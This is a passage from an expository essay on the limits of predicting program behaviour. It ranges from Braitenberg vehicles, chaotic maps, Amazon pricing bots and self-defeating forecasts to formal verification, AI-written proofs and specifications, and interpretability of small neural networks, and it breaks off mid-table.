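An onlooker might call the first vehicle timid and the second aggressive. We can also reverse the effect of light by making each wheel's speed 10 minus the sensor's reading, which gives four vehicles in all:

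| Wires | Effect of light on a wheel | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turns | In brighter light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed | Speeds it up | 6 | 4 | Away from the lamp | Goes faster |
| Crossed | Speeds it up | 4 | 6 | Towards the lamp | Goes faster |
| Uncrossed | Slows it down | 4 | 6 | Towards the lamp | Goes slower |
| Crossed | Slows it down | 6 | 4 | Away from the lamp | Goes slower |

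According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" is that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. A designer who wants a vehicle that turns towards lamps can pick either of the two middle rows, but an observer who only sees the vehicle turn cannot tell which row it came from, and may suspect something more elaborate, such as a memory of where the lamps are. "When we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity", Braitenberg wrote in a passage that opens Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015).

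The law applies best to people who can only watch. Someone who could shine a torch on one sensor at a time would soon work out the wiring. The law is also about inferring causes from behaviour, which is the reverse of prediction. We cannot predict the path from the wiring alone. The crossed vehicle in the second row never moves in a dark room, crashes in a room with one lamp, and may do something else in a room with several. In his lecture slides *Braitenberg vehicles*, Schöner accordingly attributes the function of such a vehicle to its sensors, motors, nervous system, body and structured environment together.

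Even a map of the room may not be enough to predict a vehicle's path. Suppose the lamp is directly in front of the first vehicle in the table. The two readings are equal, so the vehicle drives straight at the lamp. But if the lamp is slightly to the left, the vehicle turns slightly right, which puts the lamp further to the left and makes the vehicle turn more sharply. An error in aim too small to measure may determine which side of the lamp the vehicle passes on.

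### Errors that double

A rule that updates a single number shows how quickly such an error can grow. The *logistic map* replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r·x(1 − x), where r is a constant. Suppose r = 4 and the true starting value is 0.3, but somebody measures it as 0.3001.

| Step | From 0.3 | From 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 13 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
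| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

The forecast is good for several steps and useless by step 14. If x = sin²(πθ), each step of the map doubles θ, because 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), so any error in θ doubles too. The error in x can grow by more or less than a factor of two in a single step, but on average it also doubles until it is about as large as the range of possible values.

An ordinary computer number has 53 binary digits, so numbers just below 1 are 2⁻⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) apart. If a forecast starts with an error of that size and the error doubles at each step, it will reach about one eighth after 50 steps, and the forecast will be useless a few steps later. More precise measurement helps very little, because forecasting ten more steps requires about a thousand times the precision.

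This obstacle can arise even when a shortcut exists. The logistic map at r = 4 has one, since x after n steps is sin²(2ⁿπθ). If θ is exactly 1/5, for example, x alternates between about 0.345 and 0.905 forever, so we know at once that it will be about 0.345 at step 1,000,000. A starting value that differs from this one by 2⁻⁵³ will follow the same pattern for about 50 steps and then leave it.

A computer still runs the map deterministically, so a second run on the same machine will give the same digits. Errors arise when the starting value comes from a sensor, or when the forecaster's computer rounds numbers differently. Some forecasts stay accurate despite these errors. For almost every starting value, x spends half its time below 1/2 in the long run, so anyone can predict that fraction without measuring the start.

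### Two pricing programs on Amazon

A program's surroundings may include other programs, which respond to it according to their own rules. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (April 2011), the biologist Michael Eisen described what happened when two programs set prices. He wrote that a member of his laboratory had looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping.

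The two new copies belonged to sellers called profnath and bordeebook. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives their rules:

- Profnath set its price at 99.83 per cent of bordeebook's.
- Bordeebook set its price at about 127 per cent of profnath's.

Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's more exact figure of 1.270589 for bordeebook. This matches the prices on the day of the discovery. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price as $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times profnath's $1,730,045.91.

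Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath is always slightly cheaper than its rival. A seller in bordeebook's position may not even own the book, because a margin of 27 per cent would let it buy the rival's copy whenever somebody placed an order. But the rules have this effect when they run together:

| | Profnath | Bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Prices on the day of the discovery | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
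| Profnath updates | $2.19 million | $2.20 million |
| Bordeebook updates | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |

Each round multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so a starting price P becomes P × 1.2684ⁿ after n rounds. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and intervened. That is 10.781 times the earlier price of $2,198,177.95, and 1.268429¹⁰ is also 10.781, so exactly ten rounds separate the two prices. A new copy that started at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used one, would have passed $23 million in the 57th round.

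Nobody could have predicted this from one of the programs. If its rival had charged a fixed $40, profnath would have asked $39.93 and bordeebook $50.82, and neither price would have changed again. With both rules, the prediction takes one multiplication. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two numbers is greater than 1, and fall towards zero if it is less than 1. This is a rule interaction like the flashing hall light, except that the rules belong to competitors who have no reason to show them to each other. (AI agents that deal with one another can create the same problem.)

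Such rules were easy to set up. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) reports that third-party software let sellers keep their prices, for example, $1 below their rivals'. Two sellers who both chose that rule would drive the price down until it reached some minimum or somebody intervened. A maximum price in either program would likewise have stopped the fly book's rise. Someone who found a maximum in profnath's program could have safely predicted, without seeing bordeebook's, that profnath would never charge more than that.

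### Programs built to defy prediction

Profnath's program responded to a price. A program can also respond to a prediction about itself. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this makes some choices unpredictable in principle, even if the predictor knows everything about the person or machine that makes them. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a predictor and a chooser who meet three conditions:

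1. The chooser selects rationally from at least two alternatives.
2. Defying the prediction matters more to the chooser than any advantage one alternative has over another.
3. The chooser knows all the information that the predictor is using, and has time to work out what it implies before choosing.

If this information implied that the chooser will go left, the chooser would work this out and go right, so the prediction would be wrong. Therefore the information either implies something false about the choice or implies nothing about it.

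Many forecasts fail because somebody announces them, which a forecaster can avoid by keeping quiet. Scriven thought his case was stronger, because the chooser can work out the prediction without being told. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. He added that the argument also applies to computers, since it is simple to program one to defy predictions. He concluded that determinism does not imply that everything is predictable in principle, although we can still explain the choice afterwards.

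The predictor gains nothing by allowing for the chooser's defiance and reversing the prediction, because the chooser will work out the reversed prediction and defy that. The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, both then at Harvard, make this point in Scriven's favour in a note to their reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They object, however, that he needs a hidden premise, which they call the Compatibility Premise: that the predictor and the chooser can both do enough calculation to finish, each given how much the other does.

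Suppose, for example, that working out what someone else's calculation will produce takes 100 steps more than the calculation itself. If the chooser can do 5,000 steps, a predictor with 5,100 can work out everything the chooser will do. The chooser runs out of steps before it has reconstructed the prediction, so the prediction is correct. A chooser with 5,200 steps could defy this predictor, but a predictor with 5,300 could predict that chooser. If p and c are the numbers of steps available to the predictor and the chooser, both can finish only if

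p ≥ c + 100 and c ≥ p + 100,

which is impossible.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor, some possible chooser would defy it. Scriven wanted to show that one chooser could defy every predictor, which does not follow. In the halting proof, too, each method of prediction is defeated by a program built from that method. Scriven might answer that his chooser can keep calculating for as long as necessary, but then the predictor could too, and each would wait forever for the other to finish. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

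Their objection succeeds against secret predictions, but it doesn't affect announced ones, because a machine that receives the prediction as an input has nothing to reconstruct. The following program controls a lamp:

```
if the forecast is "on":  switch the lamp off
otherwise:                switch the lamp on
```

Philosophers have discussed such machines as *counterpredictive devices*. Nobody can give this one a correct forecast of the lamp, however fast their computer is. But the program is easy to understand, and if the machine receives no forecast, anyone who privately writes down "on" will be right. If two people give it different forecasts, one of them will be right. Scriven notes that a chooser with n alternatives can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions.

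The thesis *On the Essential Unpredictability of Certain Human Actions and Certain Mechanical Processes* argues that Laplace's all-knowing intelligence is impossible even in a wholly determined world. The lamp example supports a narrower conclusion. No intelligence can make forecasts that always reach the lamp and are always correct, but an observer who never communicates with the machine may still know what it will do.

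### Forecasts that come true after publication

The lamp makes every announced forecast wrong because it has only two settings. If it had a dimmer with settings from 0 to 100 and set itself to 100 minus the forecast, a forecast of 50 would be correct.

Social scientists had already debated whether such economic forecasts were possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people do. Simon, writing about elections, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave the same reply in *The Predictability of Social Events*, where their main example was the price of a commodity.

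Let R(p) be the result after somebody publishes the forecast p. A forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Suppose forecasts and results both lie between 0 and 100, and that R is *continuous*, meaning its graph has no jumps. The difference R(p) − p is then at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 100. Since the difference also has no jumps, it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct.

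Take an election in which a candidate would receive 58 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters favour the underdog, so the candidate loses 0.6 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50, and gains 0.6 for every point by which it falls short:

R(p) = 58 − 0.6(p − 50).

Publishing 58 reduces the result to 53.2, so that forecast is wrong. A correct forecast p must satisfy p = 58 − 0.6(p − 50), which gives p = 55. Publishing 55 lowers the candidate's result by three points, from 58 to 55, which matches the forecast.

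A situation may also have more than one correct forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic are hermits, and customers who withdraw their money because they expect a bank run are trackers. With enough trackers, a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money may be correct, and so may a forecast that nobody will.

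Palacio-Vera mainly criticises the 1954 result for requiring forecasters to know R, including how far people will believe them. If voters in the election reacted only half as strongly as the forecaster assumed, the forecast of 55 would lead to a result of 56.5. Scriven similarly objected that Simon's forecaster succeeds by knowing how people would have voted without a forecast and how they respond to one, while the voters know neither. He argued that a single voter rich enough to repeat the poll could find out both and upset the prediction.

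A forecaster who does not know R might publish each result as the next forecast. If the same election could be held repeatedly, the forecasts would be 58, 53.2, 56.1 and 54.4, approaching 55. But if the voters reacted by 1.5 points instead of 0.6, the forecasts would be 58, 46, 64 and 37, moving further each time from the correct forecast of 53.2.

Developers who retrain a machine-learning model face the same problem when its outputs influence people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and using the model then changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which guarantees that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

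### When no correct forecast exists

The 1954 argument fails if R has a jump. Scriven pointed out that one may well occur at 50 per cent, because that is where a forecast switches from one winner to the other. Suppose a candidate would receive 52 per cent without a forecast, but five points' worth of supporters will desert as soon as a forecast shows the candidate winning:

| Published forecast | Result |
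|---|---|
| 50 or less | 52 |
| More than 50 | 47 |

Every exact forecast is wrong. For example, a forecast of 52 leads to a result of 47, and a forecast of 47 leads to a result of 52. If only one point's worth of supporters were ready to desert, instead of five, a forecast of 51 would be correct, so the failure depends on the size of the group. A range such as "between 47 and 52" is correct for either size of group.

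Economic models can have the same difficulty. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters do not need continuity if they settle for being right on average. His method chooses forecasts partly at random. In the election above, a forecaster could publish 50 about 61 per cent of the time and 50.1 otherwise, and the results would be 52 and 47 respectively. Over many such elections, the average forecast and the average result would both be about 50.04. These forecasts would pass any test too coarse to distinguish 50 from 50.1, although each would be wrong by at least two points. Perdomo's guarantee also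 covers only a set of tests specified in advance, but it holds however the results depend on the forecasts. He also proves that efficient methods can find such forecasts from data.

He also shows that forecasts can pass these tests and still be useless. If banks fail with whatever probability an influential forecaster publishes, a forecast of 50 per cent is accurate as a probability, because half of them fail, but it doesn't help anyone tell which ones will. A forecast of 0 per cent would be just as accurate, and no bank would fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving a forecast by changing the outcome *steering*, as opposed to learning.

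Forecasting what will happen under each possible response is often better. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with an epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 1/2, and distancing prevents those cases. A forecast above 1/2 therefore leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no single probability is correct. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do, because the forecast influences the epidemic only through the policy. If people also stayed at home because they had read the forecast, it could be wrong too.

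Boeken and colleagues show that the usual ways of rewarding accuracy may fail to produce honest conditional forecasts. Suppose the true probability of many cases is 50 per cent with distancing and 90 per cent without it. Policymakers choose the option with the lower forecast, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the error. If the forecaster is honest, policymakers choose distancing, and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely claims that distancing makes many cases certain, policymakers reject distancing, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The lie makes many cases more likely, and nobody discovers it because distancing is never tried.

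## Proving behaviour before the program runs

Programmers can write a program so that they can prove what it will do. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically, with a machine checking every step, that a program meets its *specification*, a precise written statement of what it should do. One proof can cover every possible input. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but programmers can avoid writing the ones on which a method fails.

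### Proving a loop correct

The following program uses repeated subtraction to divide a by b. Both are whole numbers, with a at least 0 and b at least 1.

```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

For a = 17 and b = 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3. The specification is that the program ends with a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, which makes q the quotient and r the remainder.

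The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point. Here the point is just before the program compares r with b, and the invariant is

a = q × b + r, and r ≥ 0.

1. The invariant is true at the start, because q is 0 and r is a.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps it true. The new value of q × b + r is (q + 1) × b + (r − b), which equals the old one. The loop runs only if r is at least b, so r − b is at least 0.
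3. The loop ends only when r is less than b. Together with the invariant, this is the specification.
4. The loop does end, because r falls by at least 1 on each pass and never drops below 0.

If b were 0, r would never fall and the loop would run forever, so the proof depends on b being at least 1.

With a = 10³⁰ and b = 7, a computer making a billion passes a second would need about 4.5 trillion years to finish. But we can find the program's eventual output by long division, because only one pair of numbers fits the specification. The closed sets used for six million Turing machines in the S(5) proof were also invariants.

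Choosing the invariant is the hard part. "r ≥ 0" is true but too weak, because it doesn't constrain q. "q is less than 10" is too strong, because it fails for a = 100 and b = 1. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found 61 errors involving loop invariants in text that language models had written for a program verifier. The invariant was missing in 20 per cent of them, too weak in 25 per cent and too strong in 20 per cent.

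### Checking every state

A *model checker* can work without an invariant. It starts from the program's initial state, works out every state that can come next, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a forbidden state, it reports the steps that led there.

Suppose two programs, A and B, share a printer and a flag that shows whether the printer is busy. Each program waits until the flag is off, switches it on, prints, and then switches it off. The two must never print at the same time. A model checker finds this sequence:

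| Event | A | B | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Waiting | Waiting | Off |
| A sees that the flag is off | About to switch it on | Waiting | Off |
| B sees that the flag is off | About to switch it on | About to switch it on | Off |
| A switches the flag on | Printing | About to switch it on | On |
| B switches the flag on | Printing | Printing | On |

Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because both programs have to look at the flag at almost the same moment.

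Each of the two programs has three possible positions and the flag has two possible values, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. With n programs there are up to 2 × 3ⁿ states, which is 118,098 for ten programs, about 7 billion for twenty and about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ for forty. Model checkers can check larger systems by treating similar states as one or by describing large sets of states with a single formula, but these techniques do not work for every program.

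Changing the design can help more. Suppose that checking the flag and switching it on become a single step that nothing can interrupt. Then at most one program is printing at any time, and the flag is on exactly when one is. This invariant holds at the start, when the flag is off and no program is printing. A program can start printing only when the flag is off, so no other program is printing, and it switches the flag on in the same step. When it finishes, it switches the flag off. The argument works for forty programs as well as for two, and it doesn't require listing any states.

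### Languages that guarantee a program will stop

Designers can also restrict a programming language so that every program in it stops. They can allow only loops whose number of passes is set before they start. Or they can require each loop to have a whole number that decreases on every pass and cannot go below zero, like r in the division program.

The Linux operating system uses a checker of this kind. It lets users load small programs into its *kernel*, the part that controls the computer's memory and hardware, but only if the checker can prove that they will stop. Until 2019 the checker rejected every program with a loop, including harmless ones.

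For example, one program starts with x = 27 and applies the Collatz rule (halve x if it is even, otherwise replace it with 3x + 1) until x reaches 1, which takes 111 steps. But x often rises, so a checker that requires a number that falls at every step will reject the program unless the programmer supplies one. Programmers usually add a counter that starts at, say, 1,000 and falls by one at each step, and make the program stop if the counter reaches zero. The checker then accepts the program, which behaves exactly as before.

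No language of this kind can contain every program that always stops, for much the same reason that no method can solve the halting problem. Suppose every program in the language takes a text and returns a number. We can write a new program that takes the text of any program in the language, runs that program on its own text, and adds one to the result. For any other text, the new program returns 0. It always stops, but it gives a different result from each program in the language when run on that program's text, so it can't be in the language.

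Some programmers decide that the restriction is too severe. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Its developers could have made all of these programs stop, but only by forcing the loops into a highly structured form. They instead use a time limit to handle the programs that apparently never stop, which are about 10 per cent of the total.

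### The seL4 kernel

An error in a kernel can affect every other program on the computer. Researchers in Sydney wrote a small kernel called seL4 and proved that its C code always behaves as its specification requires. Someone who wants to know what the kernel will do can therefore read the specification instead of the code.

According to figures from Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written for one type of processor. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 27 for every verified line of C, and would fill about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote it by hand, and a proof assistant called Isabelle checked it. The whole project, including design, programming and new research on tools, took about 25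 person-years.

The proof also relied on the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code being correct, as the article *seL4* states. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reduced the reliance on the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C code. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what. seL4's *Verification* describes a further proof that information cannot leak between programs in ways the specification forbids. The seL4 project still tests the kernel, partly because the proofs assume that some of its code is correct.

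### Attacking a verified compiler with random programs

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct program behave wrongly. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof that the main stages of its translation preserve a program's behaviour.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers on random programs generated by Csmith. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version printed something different from the others, its compiler was probably wrong. They compared outputs because they could not predict what a random program would print without running it.

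In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In CompCert, they found six mistranslations in the *front end*, the part that first reads the program, which nobody had verified. One involved this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1. Since −1 is less than both, the function should always return 1, but CompCert's version returned 0.

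Two more faults came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction can hold only a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768. The description left out this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain caught the error, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. But in about six years of processor time, they found no mistranslations in CompCert's *middle end*, the part of a compiler that rearranges programs to make them faster. Every other compiler they tested had mistranslations there. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end rules that had caused trouble.

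### Faults in verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data and have to agree on changes even if some of them crash. They reach agreement by following a set of rules called the *protocol*. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found sixteen faults.

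| Where the fault was | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the program searching for a proof crashed, a build tool could report that any program was correct |
| *Shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
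| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines so that the system no longer ignored repeated requests. The altered system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a fault, because they had not meant the specification to cover repeated requests.

Most of the shim-layer faults came from false assumptions about the environment the programs ran in. Chapar depended on a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. When an old update arrived twice, a server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. Verdi relied on one command always reading a complete request, and a server crashed when it received only part of one. Another Verdi server ran out of memory while running code that a tool generated from the verified program, because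 the proof did not cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months without finding a fault in the protocols themselves. A sample of one year's bug reports from four similar systems without proofs contained twelve protocol faults. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the systems without proofs were much larger and had far more users. They attribute the absence of protocol faults in the verified systems to redundancy, because a mistake in verified code can survive only if a second mistake in the specification or the tools hides it.

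These faults are all consistent with the proofs. A proof shows that a program has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. For a program in a feedback loop, the proof covers the program's own rule, F, but relies on an assumption about G, the rule its surroundings follow. If a disk or a network breaks that assumption, the proof is still valid but no longer applies.

### Proofs written by AI systems

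At seL4's rate, one person writes and verifies about 350 lines of C a year. AI systems are now greatly reducing the work of writing proofs, at least for small programs.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. The models succeeded on 82.2 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically, but on 26.8 per cent in Lean, a proof assistant.

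Results in Lean have improved rapidly. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on VERINA, a set of 189 tasks. VERINA's creators reported a best score of 4.9 per cent when they introduced it in 2025. Later that year the company Harmonic reported that its system had settled 96.8 per cent, and in October 2026 Ganguly and colleagues' own system, EasyProver, settled all 189. The last two scores also count tasks where the system proved that the statement was false, so they are not strictly comparable with the first. EasyProver uses a general-purpose language model that can start copies of itself to work on different parts of a proof. On another set of 600 tasks, EasyProver settled 99.5 per cent, while the best specialised systems in an earlier 2026 study had solved 3 per cent.

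Ganguly and colleagues then made harder tasks by translating programs from the language Rust into Lean. These proofs must handle details such as numbers that grow too large for the space a computer gives them. This is easy to handle in the division program, because q and r never exceed a. EasyProver proved 52.7 per cent of 2,000 such statements, with half an hour for each.

Large programs are even harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 43 software projects, giving them 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best system proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it failed to prove often depended on facts about the whole project, such as invariants that several parts share.

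The AI systems sometimes made a proof easier by changing the program. In five cases they replaced a complicated method with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code.

Making proofs easier to produce does not settle what to prove. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), the effort of writing specifications still limits the use of formal verification. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues measured how much a good specification helps. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, to resolve 500 real problems in existing software, and counted a problem as resolved if the new code passed a set of hidden tests. The ranges in the table cover three verifiers.

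| What the model received besides the description of the problem | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification therefore helped a good deal, but one the model wrote itself did not. When Ma and colleagues had other language models check the specifications Claude wrote, only 56 per cent passed. Most of the failures left out part of the required behaviour. The checkers may have made mistakes, so these figures are estimates.

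One of the 500 problems concerned a chart whose frame cut off some of the data. The correct specification requires the frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch a point. A model that wrote only the first requirement could prove its program correct even if the program drew a frame much larger than the data.

A specification can also repeat a mistake in the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that incorrect programs satisfied. In one test of GPT-5.4-mini, the faulty code had misled the model in 17 cases, and the specification was merely too weak in 12.

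Attempts at proof expose some bad specifications. In *Vero*, an AI system could submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that two specifications contradicted each other. While preparing the projects, Ye and colleagues used this method to find several errors that human reviewers had missed. But the method cannot detect a missing requirement. If the specification of the division program required only that a = q × b + r, a program that set q = 0 and r = a would meet it, and a proof that it does so would be correct.

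## What the code and weights of an AI system reveal about its behaviour

The few lines of the division program fully determine its answers, so a proof about those lines is a proof about its behaviour. A *neural network* is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. Its code alone does not determine its outputs, which depend mostly on its *weights*, numbers set during training rather than written by a programmer.

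Making and running a language model therefore involves three texts. The training code feeds examples to the network and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. A much shorter program runs the finished network, and the weights are the numbers that this program multiplies and adds. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026 for anyone to download, has about a trillion weights. The sizes below are approximate.

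| Text | Who or what writes it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Programmers | A few megabytes, if it resembles public training software |
| Program that runs the network | Programmers | About 100 kilobytes, or a couple of thousand lines |
| Weights | The training code | About 500 gigabytes, at four bits per weight |

The weights are about five million times as long as the program that uses them. A much smaller network shows why reading that program tells us so little. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks that the center (ARC) trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. This program runs the networks for that task:

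```
h = 0
for each number x in the list:
    h = relu(A*h + B*x)
scores = C*h
```

Here h is a short list of numbers that serves as the network's memory, and "relu" replaces every negative number with 0. A, B and C are tables of weights. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

For lists of two numbers, the smallest network has ten weights. ARC also wrote a set of weights by hand that always gives the right answer:

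```
A = -1  1      B =  1      C =  1 -1
     1 -1          -1          -1  1
```

Suppose the list is 3, 5. After the first number, h is relu(3, −3), which is (3, 0). After the second, h is relu(−3 + 5, 3 − 5), which is (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. If we reverse the signs of the four weights in C, the scores become −2 and 2, and the same program picks the larger number. Someone who had only the program could not tell whether it would pick the smaller or the larger number.

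The training code is more informative, because it marks the second-largest number as the correct answer. But this shows only what the programmers wanted, and the network ARC trained on this task gets about one in 13,000 lists wrong. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and we cannot predict from this how the model will answer a particular question.

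The weights determine a network's output for any given input, and anyone who has them can find that output by running the network. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, but they are deterministic if we count the random numbers as input. Each run gives the output for only one prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of ten tokens. Reading the weights helps with prediction if we can learn from them how the network behaves on many inputs with less work than running it on each one.

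### A network that adds by turning a circle

The best-known success is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), who trained a network of about 226,000 weights to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. Clocks do the same with 12, which is why five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network was trained on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low before rising to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

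Nobody had told the network how to add. By analysing its weights, Nanda and colleagues found that it used trigonometry:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. It combines the values for a and b to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). For example, cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c).
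4. It adds up the scores for several values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

Adding 113 to a number rotates it through k full circles, back to where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113. The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One value of k would be enough in principle, but the margin would be very small. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 16 and score about 2.6.

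The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the errors on unseen pairs became even smaller. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These interventions are better evidence than the close fit alone, because they show that the network depends on the five frequencies.

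*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues' explanation does not cover how one of the layers produces the values the algorithm needs, and tries to fill this gap with a formal proof.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method in a network that adds numbers shown as images. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers showed that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different method. Someone who knew that a network had learned to add would therefore still have to look at its weights to find out which method it uses.

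### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

The adding network has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so running it on all of them is easier than understanding it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether an explanation of a network could replace some of that running. They trained 151 networks, each with 8,320 weights and a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

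These networks give each number a share of attention that grows steeply with its size, then copy the value that gets the most. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 21, 20, 20, 20, the 21 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53 per cent, and the three 20s together get 47 per cent, so the network still copies the 21.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. The table compares three of them.

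| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Analyse the network's parts separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | About 34 million |
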